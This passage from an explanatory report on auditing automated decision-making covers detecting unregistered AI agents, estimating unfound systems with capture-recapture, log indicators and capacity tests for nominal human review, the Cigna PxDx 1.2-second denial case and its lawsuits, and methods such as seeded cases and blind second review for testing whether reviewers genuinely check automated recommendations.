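Agent Detector also found all three AI components in the test that were not agents, such as a program that called a model but had no tools. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents and again flagged nothing harmless. The agent it missed connected only intermittently. The result differed from the run without administrator rights because of the timing of the scans rather than the rights themselves.

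The comparison supports the argument about twins, because both behavioural rules flagged all three twins. The perfect score is much weaker evidence. Two of the 12 agents turned up in only three of five runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the tool after earlier versions failed on some of the same programs, so those programs can't show how well it would work on new ones. With only nine harmless programs, zero false alarms is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in three.

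In practice, detection depends most on timing. In the main test, the scans ran seconds after each agent started, but the tool is meant to run once an hour. When Canale and Soulis scanned for the intermittent agent at 40 random moments, they detected it 15 times. They also tested agents that kept one connection open to a provider that shares its network addresses with other companies. Windows stores the provider's name for only a few minutes, and after 295 seconds the tool could no longer identify any of these connections. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, an agent inside a virtual machine, and an agent that reached its model through an intermediary missing from the catalogue.

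The study covers only a small part of what a search for unreviewed decisions would need to cover. None of the test programs made decisions about people. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or files, for good privacy reasons, so it can't tell whether a script is sorting CVs or photos. It also leaves out software that runs entirely in a provider's cloud, as much hiring and lending software does. It would be most useful for finding something like a recruiter's private screening script, but someone would then have to ask the recruiter what the script does.

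This kind of search also monitors employees. Canale and Soulis advise organisations under the GDPR to assume that they need an impact assessment before running such a tool on every laptop. In France, an employer with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council first. When Canale and Soulis's tool finds an agent, it shows the user a notice about the detection and the company's policy. An employer that searches event logs by staff login should expect similar questions about monitoring.

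### Comparing telemetry with the inventory automatically

A search goes out of date as soon as somebody deploys another system. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, April 2026) proposed continuously comparing the systems in use with the inventory. Many organisations already use monitoring services that log each call to a language model, including which application made it. The proposed software would read these logs on a schedule and look up each application in the inventory. If it found no match, it would create an entry marked as automatically discovered and awaiting review, and ask an administrator to assign an owner and a risk category.

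This would help because the new entry would appear without anybody having to declare it. A person would still have to work out what the system is for, because the logs show the application and the model but not the decision it is used for, which the inventory must also include. An administrator with 50 pending entries may well approve them all without finding that out.

Bandara and colleagues tested the software only once, on 6 April 2026, on a single workspace belonging to "Acme Financial Services". They describe Acme as a medium-sized financial company, but the name is often used for invented companies. The software checked the company's Amazon cloud account, found four AI models in use, and reported that one of them, a custom classifier, was missing from the inventory. The paper doesn't say what the model classified, so readers can't tell whether it affected customers.

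That discovery came from the cloud provider's own list of models, not from comparing application logs with the inventory, which is the method the paper describes in most detail. The software scanned 2,847 log records, but the results it reports from them concern personal data in the logs and an unfixed model version. Bandara and colleagues had no independent list of the company's systems, so they couldn't calculate how many the software missed or flagged wrongly. They concede that studying a single workspace limits how far the results generalise.

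The paper claims that the approach "eliminates the category of unknown AI systems", which can't be right, because it can discover only systems that already send data to a service it reads. An engineer has to connect an application to the monitoring service before it can appear there, so the approach will never find the nightly script or the officer's spreadsheet. An organisation could get more from the same idea by comparing its inventory with the logins that record outcomes.

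### Estimating what nobody has found

After several searches, an organisation can use capture–recapture to roughly estimate, from two overlapping lists, how many systems it has still not found. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease no register contains.

As an illustration, suppose an organisation finds 40 automated systems with a questionnaire and 60 with telemetry, and 24 systems are on both lists. It knows of 40 + 60 − 24 = 76 systems. Telemetry picked up 24 of the 40 systems in the questionnaire, or 60%. If it picked up 60% of all systems, then the 60 it found are 60% of the total, and the total is 100:

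40 × 60 / 24 = 100

About 24 systems would then be on neither list. Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues (2026), in *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap*, call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimator and give a formula for its uncertainty. With these numbers the standard error is 10, so a 95% interval for the total runs from about 80 to 120 systems, and the organisation might have between 4 and 44 left to find. Sangnawakij and colleagues warn that simple intervals like this can be too narrow when the overlap is small, and recommend a simulation method instead.

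The interval accounts only for chance. The method also assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that appearing on one does not make a system more likely to appear on the other. This is doubtful for software, because a large hiring platform with a contract and a project manager will probably appear in both the questionnaire and the telemetry, while a clerk's script may appear in neither. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low.

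The odds ratio measures this dependence. To calculate it, multiply the number of systems on both lists by the number on neither, and divide by the product of the numbers on only one list (here 16 and 36). It equals 1 if the lists are independent. The same two lists lead to very different totals under other values:

| Odds ratio | Systems on neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 88 |
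| 1 | 24 | 100 |
| 2 | 48 | 124 |
| 3 | 72 | 148 |

If the ratio is below 1, systems on one list tend to be absent from the other, and the simple estimate is too high. This could happen if the technical team concentrated on departments that hadn't returned the questionnaire.

The two lists alone aren't enough to tell which row is right, because the calculation needs the number of systems on neither list, which is unknown. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which discusses the method for deaths at work, quotes a warning that the assumption can't be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports a strong recommendation to use at least three sources, since assessing the dependence between two lists requires a third. An organisation that has traced its outcomes already has a good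 third list, because it can include the rule-based scripts that the questionnaire and the telemetry both tend to miss.

Matching errors can distort the estimate as much. The same system may appear as "TalentRank" in the questionnaire and "hr-score-prod" in the telemetry. If staff overlook six such matches, the overlap falls from 24 to 18 and the estimate rises from 100 to 133. Both lists also have to cover the same kinds of system over the same period. If the telemetry list includes meeting summarisers but the questionnaire covers only systems that affect people, the total will be meaningless, so the organisation should remove the irrelevant tools before calculating the estimate.

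Some systems have no chance of appearing on either list, such as a spreadsheet that makes no network connection and whose owner doesn't think of it as automated. The estimate leaves these out, which is another reason to treat 100 as a probable minimum.

The method fails if the lists don't overlap. California's agencies declared no high-risk systems in the first round, so any comparison with a technical search would have meant dividing by zero. The Chapman estimator, a correction statisticians often use, avoids this by adding one to each count. If the questionnaire finds no systems and telemetry finds 60, it gives a total of 60, suggesting that none remain to be found. An organisation in that position should ignore the estimate and find out why its questionnaire came back empty.

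## How can records show that no person took part?

The evidence that nobody reviewed a decision is mostly what its record lacks, such as an employee's login, an entry for opening the file, or enough time for a review between the recommendation and the approval. One missing entry proves little, because entries can get lost and employees may use other screens. If 5,000 refusals lack the same entry, either nobody reviewed them or the reviews happened somewhere the log doesn't cover, and the organisation that made them can check which.

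### Six indicators

An organisation can calculate the following indicators from its decision records. Each has at least one innocent explanation.

| Indicator | Formula | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Service-account share | Outcomes that a service account made final ÷ all outcomes | A reviewer chose on another screen, and the service account only saved the choice |
| Unopened share | Outcomes with no case-opened event before the decision ÷ all outcomes | The reviewer read the file on paper, in an email or in another system |
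| Approval time | Time of approval − time of recommendation | The reviewer had studied the case before the software made its recommendation |
| Batch share | Approvals in groups of ten or more by one login within a minute ÷ all approvals by employees | The reviewer examined the cases one by one and submitted them together later |
| Hourly rate | Decisions by one login ÷ hours its owner spent on reviews | Several people share the login, or a clerk enters the decisions of a panel |
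| Out-of-hours share | Decisions outside the reviewer's working hours ÷ all decisions by employees | The reviewer worked overtime or lives abroad, or the log uses another time zone |

The cut-offs of ten approvals and one minute are only a starting point. The organisation should choose its own before it looks at the results. Otherwise, it may be tempted to pick cut-offs that hide the problem.

It should also calculate each indicator separately for refusals. Suppose an employer's staff open all 2,000 applications that they accept and none of the 500 that they reject. Overall, 20% of applications are unopened, which a manager might attribute to incomplete logging, but the figure for rejections is 100%.

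The time between a recommendation and its approval is the longest that a review of the recommendation can have lasted. If the software recommended a refusal at 10:00:00 and an employee approved it at 10:00:03, the employee spent at most three seconds on it after the recommendation. If the approval came at 15:00, the employee may have spent five hours on the case or three seconds. The time from opening the case to approving it is a better measure, but it can mislead when several cases are open at once. A reviewer who opens 50 cases in separate browser tabs at 09:00 and approves them all at 09:10 appears to have spent ten minutes on each, but the average was at most 12 seconds. The organisation should therefore divide the time that passed by the number of cases open.

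The out-of-hours share is the weakest of the six as evidence about reviewers, because many people work late. It is more useful for finding software that runs under an employee's password, such as the analyst's macro that froze bank accounts at 2 a.m.

If a suspicious refusal has an innocent explanation, there is usually evidence of it elsewhere. If reviewers read the files in a document viewer, the viewer's log should show that. If they submit a day's work together at 17:00, they should have opened the cases at different times during the day. An auditor can draw 50 of the suspicious refusals at random and ask the team to show where each review took place. If the system used for the review keeps no log, the records can't show whether a review happened.

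The indicators can't show whether a review was any good, because someone can keep a file open for six minutes without reading it. Judging the quality of a review requires other evidence, such as how often reviewers change the outcome and whether they catch errors planted to test them.

### The capacity test

Any review takes staff time, so an organisation can test the claim that its staff reviewed every decision even if it doesn't know which screen they used.

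Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on human review in fields where errors can do severe harm, sets out the test. V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time a reviewer needs to review one of them properly, and C is the review time available. Full review is possible only if:

V × L ≤ C

The coverage ratio is C/(VL), the available time divided by the time needed to review every decision properly. If it is below 1, staff must either leave some decisions unreviewed or review them less thoroughly.

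Naito cites evidence on the second possibility from patent offices. When examiners are promoted and given fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Time pressure therefore affected the outcomes as well as the length of the queue. Although patent examiners tend to approve applications when short of time, a claims handler with a screen full of recommended refusals may find it easiest to refuse.

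Naito calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutional capacity. The arithmetic is sound, but the values of L and C are both disputable. An organisation could estimate L by timing experienced reviewers on a random sample of cases while they do everything the policy requires. Naito divides the work into triage (working out what kind of statement it is, and so which standard applies), judgement and response. Timing only the judgement would set L too low, because the reviewer also has to write down reasons. C should come from rosters or payroll, after subtracting leave, meetings and other duties.

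The test can show that staff didn't review everything properly, but it can't show that they did. A ratio of 0.4 means they didn't have enough time, while a ratio of 1.5 means only that they had enough. The test needs just three totals, so a regulator or a works council could run it without seeing names, case files or other personal data.

A ratio that is adequate today may not stay adequate. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the available review time postpones a shortage by only ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the workload by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. Naito therefore prefers to limit how much material enters review in fields such as patents, court filings and academic peer review, where anyone can submit as much as they like. Recruitment is quite similar. An insurer knows roughly how many customers it has, so its claims are less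 likely to grow at that rate, but it can still start with too few reviewers.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer's policy promises that an employee will review every refused claim. In one month it refuses 12,000 claims, and its records show the following (all the numbers are invented):

| How the refusal became final | Refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A service account wrote it | 7,200 | 60% |
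| An employee approved it in a batch, at a median of three seconds per case | 4,000 | 33% |
| An employee opened the case individually | 800 | 7% |

A proper review takes six minutes, so reviewing all 12,000 refusals would take 1,200 hours. The insurer's reviewers have 440 hours available in the month, roughly the time of three full-time employees. The coverage ratio is 440/1,200, so they could have properly reviewed at most 37% of the refusals.

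Staff could therefore have done at most 4,400 reviews. Even if every innocent explanation in the first table were true and staff had done all their work on unlogged screens, at least 7,600 people didn't get the review the policy promised. The insurer could object that six minutes is too long, but to cover all 12,000 refusals in 440 hours, it would have to show that a proper review takes no more than 2.2 minutes.

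Judging by the logs, the figure is probably much lower than 37%, because employees opened only 800 cases individually. The median batch approval took three seconds, so at least 2,000 of the 4,000 took three seconds or less, but the others could have taken much longer. Unless the insurer finds evidence of reviews elsewhere, between 9,200 and 11,200 refusals (77% to 93% of the total) had no real review. The full distribution of approval times would narrow that range, so an auditor should ask for it instead of the median.

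One of the six indicators is misleading here. Although 4,000 approvals took only seconds, employees approved 4,800 refusals in 440 hours, an average of about 11 an hour. That is 5.5 minutes each, close to the six minutes required. The insurer would see the problem only if it calculated the rate for each hour separately or looked at the batch share, which is 83% of all approvals by employees.

The insurer should also find out how its reviewers spent the rest of their time. Reviewing 800 cases properly takes 80 hours, and approving 4,000 at three seconds each takes just over three, which leaves more than 350 hours unaccounted for. The reviewers may have had other duties, spent far longer on the 800 cases, or done reviews that are not in the logs. Hiring five more reviewers before finding out would be a mistake, and new staff would not affect the 7,200 refusals that never reach anyone's queue.

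### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, published an investigation with The Capitol Forum into Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers. Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. For each test or treatment, the company listed the diagnoses for which it would pay. When a doctor billed for a test with a diagnosis that wasn't listed for it, software marked the claim for denial, and a Cigna medical director signed off the denial.

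According to the internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

The average comes from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked, as ProPublica explained in a follow-up that May. Each month, medical directors received a scorecard with the number of PxDx cases they had handled, and former Cigna doctors said these were counts of denials. Neither article states when the timing started and stopped, or whether Cigna divided the time for a batch by the number of claims in it.

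The volume of denials supports the figure even without timing data. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A director working eight-hour days, with no holidays and no other work, would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims over two months, so three people apparently accounted for most of the total.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Judging whether that was enough requires an estimate of L, and Cigna had its own time figures for other tasks. A later ProPublica article, republished by the US doctors' organisation PNHP, reports that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation (a request to approve treatment in advance). Cigna said such figures were the average time its doctors took, while former reviewers said they were a maximum, according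 to the passage quoted in Angry Bear's *Click and close*.

At four minutes each, reviewing the denials would have taken 20,000 hours, and Cigna's doctors spent 0.5% of that time on them. Checking a bill for a vitamin D test is probably simpler than reviewing a prior authorisation, but even if a proper review took only 30 seconds, the doctors spent just 4% of the time required. They had more time available than they spent, so both percentages measure effort rather than capacity.

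### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica it was incorrect to say that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple software that matches codes, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says that Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. It adds that patients have already had the treatment when the claim is reviewed, and that the doctor can appeal or resubmit the bill with a corrected diagnosis code.

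Much of this fairly corrects the idea that a mysterious AI was refusing people care, but whether PxDx counts as AI doesn't affect whether anyone reviewed the denials. Cigna states that medical directors "review the claims where codes don't match", but not how long they take or what they look at. After the first article, the company also gave ProPublica four examples of what it considered mischaracterisations or omissions, none of which concerned the 1.2 seconds.

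The spreadsheets are evidence of whether anyone reviewed the claims, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. Some of the 300,000 claims must have had the wrong code or been for a test the patient didn't need, and a quick denial of such a claim can be correct. In the case that opens ProPublica's investigation, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. A congressional committee chair later pointed out that Cigna's Medicare Advantage customers won about 80% of their appeals, but those appeals were about prior authorisations, so the percentage can't be applied to PxDx.

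### The lawsuits against Cigna

Several customers filed a proposed class action against Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because, by the customers' own account, doctors used the tool.

The judge disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). In his view, a plan that promises a decision by a medical director doesn't allow software to decide while the director only "pushes the button". At that stage he had to assume the customers' allegations were true, so he ruled on what the plan requires and not on what Cigna's doctors did.

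A medical officer at Cigna testified in writing that the company sends a separate letter whenever it denies a claim through PxDx, and that it had sent none for the claims of three of the customers. The three suspected that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx but had no proof. The judge accepted that PxDx had not processed their claims and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on its use. A missing record can therefore also count against the person affected, who has no access to the systems that might hold a better one.

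In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. It also denied the paragraph of the complaint that contains the 1.2-second average, and offered no other figure. According to the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the claims that went forward are that Cigna breached its duties in running the health plans and that it broke California's unfair competition law.

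As of late August 2026, the California court had not ruled on whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. One customer dropped out on 12 August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed that the plaintiffs file their request for a class action by 29 October 2026 and that written arguments on it finish in March 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx, in Connecticut, is sharing witnesses with the California case.

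### Why volume matters

Cigna's figure of "less than 1%" and ProPublica's figure of 300,000 denials can both be right. If the company also paid 94% of PxDx claims in those two months, the denials were the remaining 6% of about five million claims. Managers need the count as well as the percentage, because even a rare outcome can affect a great many people.

High volume also increases the number of mistakes that nobody catches. Naito gives the number of undetected errors as Vp(1 − d), where V is the volume of decisions, p is the probability that a decision is wrong, and d is the probability that a reviewer detects the error. The organisation sees only the errors that reviewers detect, Vpd.

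Suppose 5% of the insurer's 12,000 refusals are wrong, or 600, and a proper review catches 80% of errors. If staff properly reviewed every refusal, they would find 480 errors and miss 120. If they properly reviewed only the 800 cases they open, and errors were spread evenly, they would find 32 and miss 568. The insurer's monthly report would then show 32 errors instead of 480, and a manager who didn't know how few cases staff had reviewed could easily conclude that the software had become more accurate.

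Appeals may not reveal decisions that no person reviewed, because people often don't appeal over small sums. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Automation also lets one change affect thousands of people. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Its officials estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test. If an entry like that is wrong, everyone it affects suffers the same error, but the organisation can correct it for all of them at once. This makes errors that affect many people especially worth fixing.

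### Ranking the findings

A large organisation may find dozens of processes with little or no review, too many to fix in the same month. It can rank them by multiplying the number of people affected by a severity score, but scoring severity from 1 to 5 gives poor results. The table shows four invented findings at a council. In the last column, severity is a rough estimate of how many days' income each person loses.

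| Unreviewed decision | People a month | Severity score | People × score | Days of income lost, each and in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permit refused | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.1 each, 600 in total |
| Council tax discount refused | 4,000 | 2 | 8,000 | 1 each, 4,000 in total |
| Housing benefit suspended | 900 | 4 | 3,600 | 10 each, 9,000 in total |
| Employee dismissed | 12 | 5 | 60 | 90 each, 1,080 in total |

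The score puts parking permits ahead of housing benefit because it counts losing a job as only five times as bad as not getting a permit. Estimating the loss itself puts housing benefit first, which is more sensible. Income still leaves out delayed operations and the distress of a false accusation of fraud, so somebody has to judge those separately and give written reasons.

When estimating severity, the council should consider how soon the loss occurs and whether a later correction would undo it. A tenant whose benefit is restored after ten days may have recovered the money, but if they were evicted in the meantime, they can't easily get the home back. The council should also ask whether people know about the decision, since nobody can challenge a refusal they never hear about.

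The organisation also needs to check how many people were affected, because one person may receive several refusals and some refusals cost the person nothing. Cigna, for example, states that doctors in its network shouldn't bill patients for claims it denies through PxDx, so the number of patients who had to pay was probably well below 300,000. If the evidence gives a range, as in the insurer's case, the organisation can rank by the lower figure and note the higher one, so that a process with poor logs isn't overlooked.

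Dismissals come third in the council's list because there are so few of them. But a manager can read 12 files in a day or two, and postponing the dismissals for that long would do little harm. The council should arrange this straight away, while it works out how to review 900 benefit suspensions a month.

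## How can real review be told from routine approval?

Logs can show how long a claims handler kept a file open, but not whether the handler examined it. To find out whether reviews are real, an organisation has to know how often its system is wrong and whether its reviewers notice the errors.

### Reading the override rate

The override rate is the obvious figure to check first, but a low rate can mean either that the system makes few mistakes or that the reviewers aren't paying attention.

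The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) reports an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate is ideal if VioGén is wrong in one case in twenty and officers find those cases, but if it is wrong in one case in four, officers are missing most of its errors.

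The table shows three invented teams at an insurer. Each team reviews 1,000 recommended refusals and changes 40 of them, so all three have an override rate of 4%.

| Team | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones the team changes | Correct ones the team changes | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers, good system | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Inattentive reviewers, poor system | 200 | 40 | 0 | 160 |
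| Reviewers who pick cases at random, good system | 50 | 2 | 38 | 86 |

The team that picks at random does more harm than good, because the software alone would have made only 50 mistakes.

An override rate well below the error rate is strong evidence of routine approval. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers change 1%, they have corrected at most a fifth of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, concludes that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That conclusion is fair over hundreds of cases but not over 20, because at an error rate of 5% there is a 36% chance that 20 cases contain no errors.

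An override rate at or above the error rate is only weak evidence of real review, because reviewers may have changed the wrong cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading correction rates together with the reasons for rejections, the time spent and a qualitative review of individual cases.

To measure the error rate, the insurer can draw recommendations at random and ask experienced staff to decide those claims from the full file, without seeing what the software recommended. If 20 of 400 recommendations are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%. Counting successful appeals would underestimate the rate, because many people never appeal.

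Some decisions have no single right answer, such as which of two good candidates to interview. The European Union paper recommends giving reviewers criteria for a good decision in such cases. The organisation could also have several experts decide each sampled case and count a recommendation as wrong only if most of them reject it.

### Too much trust and too little

The usual explanation for a low override rate is that reviewers trust the system too much (automation bias). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. Ghanem cites a review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions did little to reduce it. Reliable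 systems make the bias worse because, when errors are rare, reviewers get little practice at finding them and few reminders that they exist.

But many reviewers often override the system's recommendations, and sometimes they are wrong to. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return borrowed money, then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The professionals saw 12 pairs of these "applicants" and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

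The researchers randomly gave the professionals no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The professionals knew which kind they had, and the researchers had warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs at the same low rate. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because participants overrode even the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

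The advice still affected whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. An employer looking only at the override rate would have concluded that the reviewers were judging independently, and would have missed the discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

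The task was artificial because recruiters rarely hire people to add up numbers, and participants had no CVs to read. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override advice, since a reviewer without it can reject good advice as easily as bad.

Judges also often override algorithmic recommendations. The best evidence in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, comes from a randomised field trial with 1,891 cases. Judges who received a risk score before deciding on pretrial release followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. In Virginia, researchers found that a defendant's race helped predict when judges departed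 from a sentencing tool's advice, and that these departures meant longer sentences for black defendants.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too much on such tools, and in Virginia the tool's influence fell over time. Claims handlers may well behave differently, because judges have more independence and nobody scores them on cases closed per hour. An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers are too trusting or too sceptical, and has to test them.

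### Seven conditions and their indicators

Ghanem lists what a reviewer needs and an indicator for each condition. The wording here is simplified:

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task without the system, and keeps in practice | Share of seeded errors caught when working unaided |
| Time | The reviewer has more time than a competent review takes | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue |
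| Information | The reviewer can see the evidence, where it came from and how uncertain the system is | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgement first | The reviewer records a view before seeing the recommendation | Share of decisions with such a record; how often the view differs from the recommendation |
| Vigilance | The reviewer encounters seeded errors and varying reliability | Seeded errors caught over time; override rate against the system's error rate |
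| Independence | The reviewer is not on the team that builds or runs the system | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Power to stop | The reviewer has a tested way to halt the system before it does harm | Time taken to halt it in drills |

Ghanem wrote the list for software security and reports no new experiment, so it is a well-argued but unproven proposal. Most of it applies easily to other kinds of automated decision. For an insurer, the power to stop could mean letting a handler who spots a faulty rule hold back the whole day's refusals.

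Some indicators are much stronger than others. An organisation chart can show that a reviewer works in another department, but not that they feel free to disagree. The indicators for competence, judgement and vigilance are stronger because they measure what reviewers do with actual cases.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known error, placed in a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. The European Union paper describes an airport version, Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fictional threats into real X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether they caught each one.

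An insurer could do the same with claims:

1. Copy a past claim that the insurer rightly paid, and change the names and other identifying details.
2. Introduce one realistic error, such as an age of 30 years for pipes that a plumber replaced in 2021, so that the software recommends refusal.
3. Put the claim in an ordinary queue, and block any letter or payment that would result from it.
4. Record whether the reviewer corrects the recommendation, and tell them the result afterwards.

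If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. The insurer can check this rate against how often reviewers change real recommendations. If 5% of real recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, they should change at least 3.5% of all recommendations. If they change only 1%, the seeded errors are probably easier to spot than real ones, or the reviewers have learned to recognise the seeded ones.

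The main weakness of test claims is that reviewers may learn to recognize them. The claims may all lack a phone history, for example, or arrive on the first Monday of the month. Staff who notice will examine those claims carefully and approve the others with little scrutiny, so the catch rate will be high even though real claims are barely reviewed. Ghanem advises keeping test sets confidential and rotating them. The insurer can also compare how long reviewers spend on test claims and real ones, since a large difference suggests that reviewers can tell the two apart.

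Seeded cases also test only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. To measure how much this matters, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the system's own errors that reviewers miss by the share of independently seeded errors that they miss. If reviewers miss 60% of the system's errors but 30% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 2, meaning they miss the system's errors twice as often as the seeded test suggests. This can happen when reviewers and software depend on the same bad data. For example, a handler who takes the age of the pipes from the same database as the software will make the same mistake.

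People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, so reviewers who see ten seeded errors a day may be more alert than they would be with one a month. This is a good reason to keep seeding permanently, but it also means the catch rate measured with seeded cases doesn't apply to a queue without them.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another qualified person decides the same case without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The cases are real, so reviewers can't recognise them as tests, and the method can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant in a test case.

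The European Union paper describes two forms of this "four-eyes principle", in which either one person checks another's decision afterwards or both decide separately. Deciding separately is the better way to detect nominal review, because a second reviewer who sees that both the software and a colleague chose refusal has even more reason to agree.

The sample must include cases where the first reviewer agreed with the system, because that is where routine approval occurs. Suppose an insurer has second reviewers decide 300 claims that the first reviewers refused on the system's recommendation, and they would have paid 20 of them. A third person finds that 12 of those 20 refusals were wrong, which is 4% of the sample. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong before review, the first reviewers removed only about a fifth of the errors. But with 300 cases, the true error rate after review could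 be from 2% to 7%, so the insurer would need a larger sample before blaming anyone.

Disagreement alone doesn't show who was right, so the third person is necessary. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong because they had the same training or because the file was missing a document. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written computer programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

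A second review usually comes after the decision has taken effect, and it helps only the people in the sample. The European Union paper therefore recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample represents different groups.

Written reasons make reviews easier to audit. If a form asks for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the automated decision, agreeing is less work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason for agreement too, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Reviewers can paste in the same reason each time, but the repetition is easy to find.

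### Recording the reviewer's judgement first

An organisation can also hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The European Union paper gives the example of radiologists who make an initial judgement before seeing the AI's findings. The organisation can then measure how the recommendation influences each reviewer.

Suppose a handler decides 500 claims before seeing the software's recommendations, and differs from the software on 60. After seeing the recommendations, the handler switches to the software's decision on 54 of the 60. Someone should then check whether the software was right on those 54 claims. If it was right on 50, the handler was sensibly accepting good advice. If it was right on only 20, the handler was giving up correct decisions because the software disagreed.

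Hiding the recommendation until reviewers have formed their own view may improve reviews as well as measure them. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI's answer if they had to form their own view first. Ghanem also hypothesises, but has not established, that reviewers who judge first miss fewer of the errors that the machine misses. The hypothesis would be wrong if it made no measurable difference whether reviewers judged before or after seeing the recommendation.

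The method doesn't work if the reviewer can see the score on another screen, or if the software has already sorted the queue into likely refusals and likely payments. A reviewer in a hurry can also enter "refuse" every time and wait for the recommendation, but their first decisions will then be nearly identical and made within seconds. The method can't reveal an error that the reviewer and the software both make independently, and it takes too long for urgent decisions.

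### Comparing reviewers

If an organisation allocates cases at random, each reviewer should receive about the same share of wrong recommendations, so large differences in their override rates must come mostly from the reviewers. Suppose five handlers each review 400 recommendations, of which 5% are wrong. Four of them change between 12 and 20 recommendations, and the fifth changes none. A handler who caught 70% of errors would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of changing none.

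The comparison doesn't show which reviewer is best. The one who changes 20 recommendations may be the most careful or the most biased. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some made better pretrial decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and others made worse ones. The better judges paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, while the worse ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which was a poor predictor of how those people would behave. The organisation has to examine the outcomes of overrides to tell such reviewers apart.

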